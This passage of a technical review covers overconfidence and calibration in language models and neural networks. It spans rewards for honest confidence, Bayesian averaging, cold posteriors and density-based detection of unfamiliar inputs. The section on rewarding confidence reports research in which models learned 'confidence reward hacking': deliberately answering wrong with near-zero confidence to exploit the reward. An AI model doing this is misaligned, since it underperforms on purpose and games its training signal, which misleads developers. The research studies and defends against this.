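The tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but made every model less well calibrated. The chat format made calibration slightly worse still. Because the developers released only the finished models, the comparison does not show which stage of the tuning worsened calibration.

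### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the tuned models were especially confident in answers that appeared to be their own. They showed each model a question with one of the four options given as the answer, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct.

All six models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". The difference in stated percentages was only 1.5 points for the larger Llama model but 35 for the larger Qwen model.

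This suggests that presenting a model's answer as if it came from the user, before asking for a confidence, could improve calibration without retraining. Doing so reduced the ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure of confidence. But the test favours this remedy because the models had to judge all four options in turn. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. In ordinary use, a model judges only the answer it has chosen, which is right much more often.

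Temperature scaling can also be applied to language models, but its effects on whole texts are less predictable. In practice, a program divides each token's logits by the temperature separately, because normalising the probabilities of all possible texts would take too much computation. Mattei and Loureiro use a tiny model to show that this can have the opposite of the intended effect. Their model writes two symbols, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with a probability of 0.51. The second is 1 with a probability of 0.51 if the first was 1, and 0.01 if it was 0.

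At T = 1 the text's entropy is 1.074 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces it to 1.053, as expected, but lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 1.077, because the first symbol is then more likely to be 1, which leads to the more uncertain second symbol. A temperature that makes each token less certain may therefore not make the whole answer less certain.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence and include that number in the reward. The reward needs careful design. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence c. If the penalty were simply the distance between c and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average penalty would be

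p · (1 − c) + (1 − p) · c = p + (1 − 2p) · c

For any p above one half, this is lowest at c = 1, so the model would do best to claim certainty about an answer that is right 60% of the time. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, whose average is

p · (1 − c)² + (1 − p) · c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model's stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero only when c = p, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The logarithmic score, which gives log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also proper, and next-token training uses it.

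Training with a proper scoring rule alone can still teach a model to give bad answers. If the model deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence near zero, its confidence earns a nearly perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. The last column of the table shows the average reward when a model makes a real attempt at a question it has a 50% chance of getting right and states a confidence of 50%. The correctness-only reward does not depend on the stated confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0 under every reward in the table.

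| Reward | If right | If wrong | Real attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Brier | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −0.25 |
| Logarithmic | log c | log(1 − c) | −0.69 |
| Correctness and Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.25 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 1 + log c | log(1 − c) | −0.19 |
| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + log(1 − c) | 0.15 |

Rewarding only correctness encourages the model to make a real attempt but gives it no reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues proposed adding a point for correctness to the Brier score, which encourages both. If the model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never negative and rises with p. Adding the same point to the logarithmic score is not enough, because when p is below about 65%, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence still scores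 higher.

Tan and colleagues worked out general conditions that rule out this kind of hacking. They then trained language models on questions about text and on math problems. The models learned to hack some of the vulnerable rewards by choosing which questions to answer wrongly. The rewards that met the conditions resisted this hacking.

Proper scoring rules also differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, stating 90% or 50% carries the same penalty, 0.04. Under the Brier–log hybrid, the penalty is 0.13 for stating 90% but only 0.05 for stating 50%. Under the hybrid, a model that has not learned its exact chances is therefore safer stating a confidence that is slightly too low. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence. In their experiments,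 the trained models tended towards whichever error their reward penalised less.

### Confidence that stays bunched at high values

Even a well-designed reward can only act on the confidence values that a model states during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models' answers to mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers.

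They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the combination of correctness and Brier score. The ECE fell, but the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones did not improve. The model had shifted probability among a few commonly used confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, without learning which answers were more likely to be wrong. On a harder set of problems, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

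The reason lies in how reinforcement learning updates the model. If the model states confidence value i with probability π_i, the gradient of the average reward J for that value's logit is

π_i · (u_i − J)

where u_i is the average reward for stating that value. A value that the model rarely states therefore receives only a small update, even if it would earn a much better reward. Suppose that an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model can state a confidence of 0.95 or 0.5. If it states 0.5 only 1% of the time, the gradient for that value is about 0.002. If it states each value half the time, the gradient is about 0.05, or 25 times as large.

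To avoid this, Wang and colleagues add supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the question's success rate and either 1, if the answer is right, or 0, if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The average target is 0.6, the same as the success rate.

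Without balancing, 61% of the confidence targets would be exactly 0 or 1, so the training set includes equal numbers of answers for each target value. The model learns the target confidence for every answer but learns the reasoning only from correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this extra stage improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, while accuracy stayed similar.

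### Measurements on frontier models

Tests of leading commercial models in 2026 show that some are still markedly overconfident. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured models' calibration when filling gaps in proofs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for Gemini 3, although Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model. At the highest confidence level, the error was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5, so users could largely rely on those two models when they were most confident.

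A newer OpenAI model was far less reliable at high confidence on a different task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for almost all its answers.

| Condition | Answers at 90 or above | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
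| Buried evidence | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across the confidence levels. The ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also uses a signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. For the answers in the table, that gap is 15.6 percentage points in the clean condition and 17.0 with buried evidence.

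Confidence can still be informative on much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. They excluded 13 in an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714 for separating successes from failures. The model had already left out the conjectures it considered hardest, which probably made the rest more difficult to rank.

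A model can be too confident in particular answers and still underestimate its overall ability. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent models to estimate their own scores on an index of AI capability. Their estimates were too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave an estimate similar to that of Haiku 5.5, a model from a smaller tier. Letting the models search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their estimates. Variengien suggests that models may base their view of themselves more on training text about earlier AI systems than on their own performance.

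## The view that a single fitted model hides its own uncertainty

Many different settings of a network's parameters can fit the same training data about equally well, but they often give different results on inputs unlike those data. Training normally keeps only one of these settings. The sixth explanation is that a model is overconfident because its result comes from that one setting and doesn't reflect how much the results from the others vary.

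Suppose ten classifiers all label a familiar photograph "cat" with 99% confidence. For an unfamiliar one, five give 99% to "cat" and five give 99% to "dog". Each classifier is still 99% confident on its own, but averaging their predictions gives each label 50%.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) apply the same argument to densities in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They see no reason to trust a single network's density for an unfamiliar image more than a single network's label for it, because many density models could explain the same training images.

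### Averaging over many models

Bayesian inference gives each parameter setting θ a weight that depends on the training data D:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) · p(θ)

The prior p(θ) states which settings are plausible before any data arrive, and is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The result p(θ|D) is the posterior. The prediction for an input x is then an average over all models:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) · p(θ|D) dθ

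Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, but there are several approximations. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) adds noise to the parameter updates so the parameters keep moving among good settings, and saves copies of them at intervals. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, usually a Gaussian that treats the parameters as independent.

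The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network with parameters θ*. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ*, whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(θ|D) at θ*. The variance is small in directions where the training loss rises steeply, because the data determine the parameters well there, and large where the loss is flat. The method is fast because it needs only ordinary training first. But Unlu and Aitchison (2021), in *Gradient Regularization as Approximate Variational Inference*, point out that ordinary training may end in a narrow dip of the loss that generalises poorly.

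### A ceiling on confidence far from the data

A ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 far from its training data, as Hein and colleagues proved. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that uncertainty about the last layer alone is enough to prevent this in a classifier with two classes. Let φ be the features that the earlier layers compute, and let the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The averaged confidence is then approximately 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), where

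z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ)

The numerator is the ordinary score, and φᵀΣφ is the variance of that score across the possible last layers. Far out along a ray, the features grow in proportion to distance. The score and its standard deviation then grow at the same rate, so z approaches a constant. In the limit, |z| is at most

‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ_min)

where λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

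In the earlier ReLU classifier example, the gap between two class scores grew by 0.5 per unit of distance. Suppose the standard deviation of the gap also grows by 0.5 per unit.

| Distance | Single model | Average over last layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 79.3% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 82.9% |

The averaged confidence never exceeds 83.1%. But if the standard deviation grows by only 0.1 per unit, the ceiling is 99.97%, so the ceiling that the theorem guarantees is not always low.

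Its height depends on the variance of the prior. A wider prior lowers confidence everywhere, including on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior using both familiar data and images of random noise, because familiar data lie close to the training examples. They preferred priors that gave low confidence on the noise.

The theorem covers classifiers with two classes, but the experiments also include classifiers with ten. The table gives the mean confidence of a single network and of two Laplace approximations. The last row for each dataset uses noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 2,000.

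| Trained on | Images | Single network | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 62.5% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.2% | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 66.3% | 56.0% | 39.9% |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |

The last-layer method worked very well on scaled noise for CIFAR-10 but failed on scaled noise for MNIST. On images of house numbers, it lowered confidence by about 17 percentage points, but the AUROC for separating these images from photographs rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. Pearce and colleagues found similarly small gains from methods designed to capture uncertainty.

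The averaging can also make a model underconfident. In a test with only two kinds of digit, the last-layer method reduced mean confidence on familiar digits from 99.9% to 79.4%. It did not move the decision boundary, so accuracy did not fall, and 79.4% was probably far too low.

### Why averaging densities changes so little

For generative models, how the networks are combined matters a lot. When Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers kept almost the same likelihood advantage over photographs.

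Averaging the five models' likelihoods could hardly have removed the house numbers' advantage over the photographs, which was about 3,300 bits per image. The average of five likelihoods is at least one fifth of the largest, so its logarithm is at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, below that of the model with the highest likelihood. Even if four of the five models had assigned the house numbers no density at all, their average likelihood would still have been far higher than that of the photographs.

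Averaging class probabilities works differently from averaging densities, because class probabilities cannot exceed 1. If five confident models disagree about a label, their average is less confident than the individual predictions. A density has no upper limit, so one enormous density can dominate the average even when the other models assign small ones.

The disagreement between the models can still be informative, even if all of them give house numbers a high likelihood. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, scored images with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

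WAIC(x) = mean of log p_θ(x) − variance of log p_θ(x)

The mean and variance are taken over separately trained models, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. Because the penalty is a variance, it grows with the square of the disagreement between models. The 3,300-bit advantage of house numbers is about 2,290 nats, so if the models agreed closely on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would cancel it. That deviation is only about 0.02 bits per dimension, which would be easy to miss when comparing average likelihoods.

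The table gives the AUROC for one model's likelihood and for WAIC with five models. The ImageNet pictures were reduced to CIFAR-10's size. OMNIGLOT is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Model | Likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Glow | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Glow | 0.938 | 0.956 |
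| FashionMNIST | MNIST | VAE | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| FashionMNIST | OMNIGLOT | VAE | 0.568 | 0.796 |

Choi and colleagues were surprised that WAIC worked so well. When they fitted several Gaussians to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. WAIC should therefore fail on any atypical input about which the models agree. In their Glow models, however, the distance of the latent codes from the origin varied more between models for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10 photographs, and WAIC could detect that variation.

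The benefit of using an ensemble did not extend to every kind of data. On credit card transactions, a single model detected fraud with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.947 for the ensemble.

These results support only part of the sixth explanation. Networks disagree more about some unfamiliar images, and this disagreement can be used to detect them. But neither disagreement nor the extrapolation view explains why the reversal so consistently favours house numbers.

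### Bayesian autoencoders

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato discard the size of the likelihood entirely and keep only the disagreement. They use MCMC to sample M sets of VAE parameters, and compute each model's share of the total likelihood of an image:

w_m = p(x|θ_m) / Σ_j p(x|θ_j)

Their score is 1/Σ w_m². It equals M when all M models give the image the same likelihood, and approaches 1 when one model's likelihood is far above the rest. A low score therefore suggests an unfamiliar input. With five models, the score falls from 5 to 1.05 if one log-likelihood is 5 nats above the other four. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, 5 nats is less than 0.01 bits per dimension, so the score responds to very small differences.

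They tried two versions, one with a single encoder and several decoders, and one that samples both the encoder and the decoder. The table compares the second version's AUROC with that of other VAE-based scores. For the last row, they trained on eight of the ten kinds of clothing, treated the other two as unfamiliar, and averaged the results over five such splits.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Ratio to altered images | WAIC | Disagreement |
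|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.541 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.293 | 0.814 |
| Eight kinds of clothing | Two other kinds | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.446 | 0.683 |

Disagreement did best in all three tests, but the tests left out the best-known reversal, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers. The comparison also somewhat favours disagreement because it used VAEs, and the ratio to altered images works much better with autoregressive models.

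WAIC did worse than guessing in two of the tests. Choi and colleagues had found that their VAEs trained on images of clothing detected unfamiliar images poorly until the researchers reduced β, the weight of the KL term, to 0.1. WAIC's near-perfect results with Glow may therefore be weak evidence of how well it works with other models.

Accounting for uncertainty about the parameters can also correct a VAE decoder that predicts its smallest variance in an empty region of the latent space. Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022) note in *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations* that maximum likelihood favours a larger variance there. A wide distribution would spread a little density over the training images, while a narrow one would add almost none. The network can still predict a small variance because it is only extrapolating in that region.

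They therefore drop the predicted variance and derive the uncertainty from the spread of possible networks. When they trained an ordinary autoencoder and then applied a Laplace approximation, the uncertainty grew with distance from the data, as intended, but it was poorly calibrated on familiar images and had little to do with their content.

Their own method updates the approximation throughout training. At each step it samples a network, adjusts the mean parameters, and adds the new curvature to a running sum in which older curvatures gradually count for less. With this method, the uncertainty followed the pen strokes of familiar digits and still increased with distance from the data. The method keeps only an approximate diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, because the full matrix would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

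### Overconfident posteriors in simulation-based inference

The true density of photographs is unknown, so a model's density can't be compared with it. Simulation-based inference allows a stricter test. Scientists often have a simulator that turns physical parameters into data, but no formula for the likelihood. They train a network, often a normalizing flow, to estimate the posterior over the parameters for any given data. To check the network, they can draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them, and count how often the network's 95% region contains the true parameters.

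Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2022), in *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran this check on a range of neural and older methods. Every method could produce regions that were too small, which contained the truth less often than stated. Averaging the posteriors from several networks gave more reliable regions. This helps here because each network's posterior must integrate to one over the parameters, so networks that favour different values widen the combined region.

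### What a posterior temperature does

Researchers can also narrow or widen a posterior on purpose. They write it as

p_T(θ) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T), with U(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ)

The tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior at temperature T = 1. It concentrates on the best-fitting models when T is below 1 (a cold posterior) and spreads more widely when T is above 1 (a warm posterior).

Suppose we measure an unknown quantity θ 100 times, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and a flat prior. Up to a constant, U is 100 · (θ − m)²/2, where m is the average measurement. Dividing U by T gives a Gaussian posterior with mean m and variance T/100. Its standard deviation is 0.1 at T = 1 and 0.032 at T = 0.1. The smaller value is what 1,000 measurements with the same average would give at T = 1, so setting T to 0.1 counts each of the 100 measurements ten times.

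If the prior is not flat, this formula sharpens it too. Many researchers instead divide only the likelihood part by T. In variational inference, this amounts to multiplying the KL term by a number below 1, much as β does in a VAE.

### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that temperatures below 1 gave better predictions, although T = 1 should be best on average if the prior and likelihood are right. When they used MCMC to sample the weights of a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, both accuracy and log-likelihood on test images were significantly better at temperatures below 0.1 than at 1, and the improvement persisted down to 0.0001. At that temperature, the 50,000 training images are weighted as if there were 500 million. For a network that judges whether film reviews are positive, the best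 temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way. Cold posteriors beat that network and also improved the expected calibration error. Averaging over models therefore helped only when the range of models was much narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes.

Poor sampling did not seem to be the cause. Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the prior of some small networks, so in theory T = 1 had to be best. Their sampler agreed with a more exact one, and both did best at T = 1. On the real data, changing the batch size or the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and larger networks needed lower temperatures.

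The effect also appears outside classifiers. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that agents learning simplified Atari games with Bayesian networks scored higher at lower temperatures.

### Competing explanations for the effect

One explanation is that the labels are unusually reliable, because people who build datasets tend to leave out ambiguous images. If an image is included only when four people agree on its label, that label provides as much evidence as four labels, and a temperature of 1/4 would weight it correctly. Unlu and Aitchison justify their low temperatures this way. But according to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), such curation explains only part of the effect.

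Data augmentation could have a similar result. Networks usually train on flipped and shifted copies of each image, but each image enters U only once. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites 2022 work arguing that the effect depends on the architecture and that data augmentation does not remove it for all models.

The prior may also be part of the problem. When Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their Gaussian prior, a typical one assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Cooling the posterior reduces the influence of such networks. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) notes, however, that better priors have helped in some cases but not others.

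That work argues more generally that the effect occurs only if the ordinary posterior underfits, giving too much weight to models that explain the data poorly. Cooling corrects this underfitting, but any of the other proposed causes could still be responsible for it. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of its three factors alone, so there may be no single cause.

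Variational inference can add its own error. Huix, Durmus and colleagues proved in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) that for networks with one very wide hidden layer, the fitted distribution approaches the prior regardless of the data unless one reduces the weight of the KL term.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in linear regression, even with the correct prior and likelihood. Gaussian mean field variational inference treats all parameters as independent, so it replaces the posterior covariance Σ with a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1/(Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ.

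Suppose the prior variance is 1 and all the training inputs lie along one diagonal line, where the data reduce the variance of the prediction to 0.01. The data provide no information at right angles to that line, so the variance there should stay at 1. The table shows the variance the approximation gives instead for an input of length 1, and the temperature that would correct it.

| Parameters | Input | Exact variance | Approximate variance | Correct temperature |
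|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Along the data | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.51 |
| 2 | At right angles | 1 | 0.020 | 50.5 |
| 1,024 | Along the data | 0.01 | 0.912 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | At right angles | 1 | 0.912 | 1.10 |

The approximation is underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, so no single temperature is right for both. Odgers and colleagues proved that for test inputs distributed like the training inputs, the average variance is never too small. On real regression datasets, the best temperature for familiar data was below 1. For unfamiliar data it was always higher, and often above 1.

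This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues sampled with MCMC and did not treat the parameters as independent. Their tests also used data from the same source as the training data, so the results do not show that a cold posterior is better on unfamiliar inputs.

### Two temperatures with opposite uses

When developers apply temperature scaling to a network's output scores, they usually choose a temperature T above 1 to soften the predictions, because a single network is typically overconfident. Researchers usually choose T below 1 for posteriors, because an average over the full posterior can be underconfident on familiar data.

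The two temperatures also act on different inputs. Suppose the best-fitting network has a gap of 4 between two class scores for each of two images. Across the models in the posterior, the gap is the same for the first image but has a variance of 25 for the second. The table uses the same approximation for averaged confidence as before.

| Temperature | Output scores, either image | Posterior, models agree | Posterior, models disagree |
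|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 70.7% |

Raising either temperature lowers confidence, but the output temperature affects both images in the same way because it doesn't depend on other models. The posterior temperature affects only the image on which the models disagree.

Cooling a posterior therefore has its largest effect where the data are least informative. In the earlier example of a classifier far from its training data, averaging over last layers limited the confidence to 83.1%. At a posterior temperature of 0.1, the limit rises to 99.4%. At zero, only the best-fitting network remains, and its confidence can approach 100%.

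## Would a perfect density model still rate unfamiliar inputs too highly?

The explanations differ on whether a better model would help. Suppose a model had learned the exact density of photographs. If it still gave house numbers a higher density, more training could not correct this, and people would have to use the density differently. If it did not, the problem would be in what today's models learn.

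### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model can fail. They start from the principle that whether an object is unusual should not depend on how we record it. Recording the data through an invertible function f keeps all the information but changes the density. In one dimension, for an increasing f with slope f′,

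new density at f(x) = p(x) / f′(x)

Now let f be the data's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value no larger than x. Its slope is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. For a standard Gaussian, the density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3, about 90 times lower. f maps these two values to 0.5 and 0.9987, where the density is 1 in both cases, so neither the density nor a typicality test can distinguish them. The same method works in higher dimensions, one coordinate at a time.

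Le Lan and Dinh also prove that other changes of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Pixel values weren't designed for anomaly detection, so even the exact density over them can miss what people find unusual. Le Lan and Dinh illustrate this with 15,625 coloured pixels. About one in 1,000 is white, and nearly all the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 almost black shades. White stands out to a person but has the same density as each of these dark shades. A detector using the exact density would flag only a slightly lighter dark grey.

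The coordinate argument does not directly apply to PixelCNN, which assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values. Relabeling those values does not change their probabilities, so the reversal in PixelCNN must have another cause. The pixel example still applies, because a single shade of black is as rare as white.

### Detection needs two densities

Li and colleagues argue that the density of familiar data answers the wrong question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

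p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A model of the familiar data provides only the denominator of the density ratio. Changing the coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Andi Zhang (2022) likewise calls the ratio a principled method rather than a mere fix in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*.

In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values come from a Gaussian with mean 0, unfamiliar values come from a Gaussian with mean 2, and the model is a Gaussian with mean μ. All three have variance 1. The table shows how well the model's density detects the unfamiliar values.

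| Model's mean μ | KL divergence from the familiar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| towards −∞ | towards infinity | towards 0.921 |

The logarithm of the ratio is 2x − 2, so the best detector treats larger values as more unusual. A model centred far to the left does the same. Its error helps only because of its direction, and an equally large error to the right reduces detection to guessing.

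The exact density does not cause a reversal in that example, but it can if the unfamiliar data vary less than the familiar data. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar values both have mean 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 0.9. The exact density has an AUROC of 0.47 for a single value, 0.37 for ten independent values and about 0.15 for 100. House-number pixels vary less than photograph pixels by a similar proportion, although neighbouring pixels are far from independent, unlike the values in this example.

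The reversal can also occur on real images without a deep network. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 photographs. Using its density to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.02. But a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs, so this result does not show what a perfect model would do.

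Li and colleagues also tested whether models that fit familiar data better are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, to a classifier's features of ImageNet photographs. As they replaced the fitted covariance with a generic one, the mixture fitted familiar photographs worse but detected unfamiliar ones steadily better. With their Real NVP flows, a better fit to faces initially raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images but eventually lowered it.

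A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet was reasonably good at detecting that wildlife photographs from iNaturalist were unfamiliar, but failed badly on close-up textures. It had never trained on the texture collection, yet it often restored noisy textures accurately, so its loss on them was low. These experiments show that a better fit does not reliably improve detection, but they don't show that a perfect fit would fail, because all the models are imperfect.

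### When the true density is zero

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute high densities on unfamiliar inputs to errors in the models. They would not expect the distribution behind CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, to produce a house number even in infinitely many draws. If it never does, the true density of house numbers under that distribution is zero, and a perfect model would separate them from CIFAR-10 images without error. Any positive density a model assigns them is then an estimation error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

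Their account also has to explain why the models never generate images of house numbers. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally likely, and 100 possible unfamiliar ones. If a model moves a ten-thousandth of its probability to the unfamiliar images, each of them has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each familiar image has left. Yet only one sample in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the average log-likelihood of familiar images falls by just 0.0001 nats.

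The error could be far smaller for real images. The Glow model trained on photographs has a divergence from house numbers of about 1,000 bits per image, which suggests that it gives all house numbers together a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Removing such an error would barely improve the likelihood that training maximizes, and nobody would see the error in the model's samples.

PixelCNN++ can avoid such errors, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found for flows. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to give chosen unfamiliar images a low likelihood, its likelihood for familiar images stayed high. They attribute the errors that occur without this extra training to the combination of architecture and maximum likelihood training.

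They also object that no detector could be perfect if the sources overlapped. This objection is weaker, because a very small overlap would cause too few errors to notice.

### Energy-based models

If estimation error causes the reversal, training that searches for misplaced density should reduce it. Some energy-based models use such training. A network assigns each image an energy E(x), and the density is

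p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

where Z makes the total probability one. Z is too expensive to compute, but it is the same for every image, so ranking images requires only their energies. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model itself generates. If the model puts density in the wrong place and the sampler finds it, training removes it.

Du and Mordatch (2019) trained an energy-based model on CIFAR-10 in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.63, compared with 0.32 for PixelCNN++ and 0.24 for Glow. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) raised this to 0.91 and suggests that exploring the model's density more efficiently during training removed false peaks.

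The improvement depends on the training method. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) trained an energy-based model to remove noise from real images, without generating any images during training, and the model still rated images of house numbers above its training data. *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models* (2022) attributes high densities on unfamiliar inputs to samplers that explore too little and use the wrong balance of step size and noise.

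In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) compared energy-based models trained by three methods with flows, using image and tabular data. On average, two of the methods gave better detection than flows, by 11.9% and 4.3%, and the third was 4.3% worse. Adding narrow bottlenecks to the networks improved detection of natural images with every method, which suggests that energy-based models also rely on local detail. Wang and colleagues add that the densities of these models can be inaccurate away from the training data, so a model that ranks inputs correctly has not necessarily learned the true density.

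In *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026), the ImageNet photographs to which an energy-based model assigned the highest density had sharp contours, while those with the lowest density were blurrier or had regular patterns. This suggests that a strong density model need not assign higher density to simple or smooth images, although the comparison covers only familiar photographs.

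### Why tables rarely show the reversal

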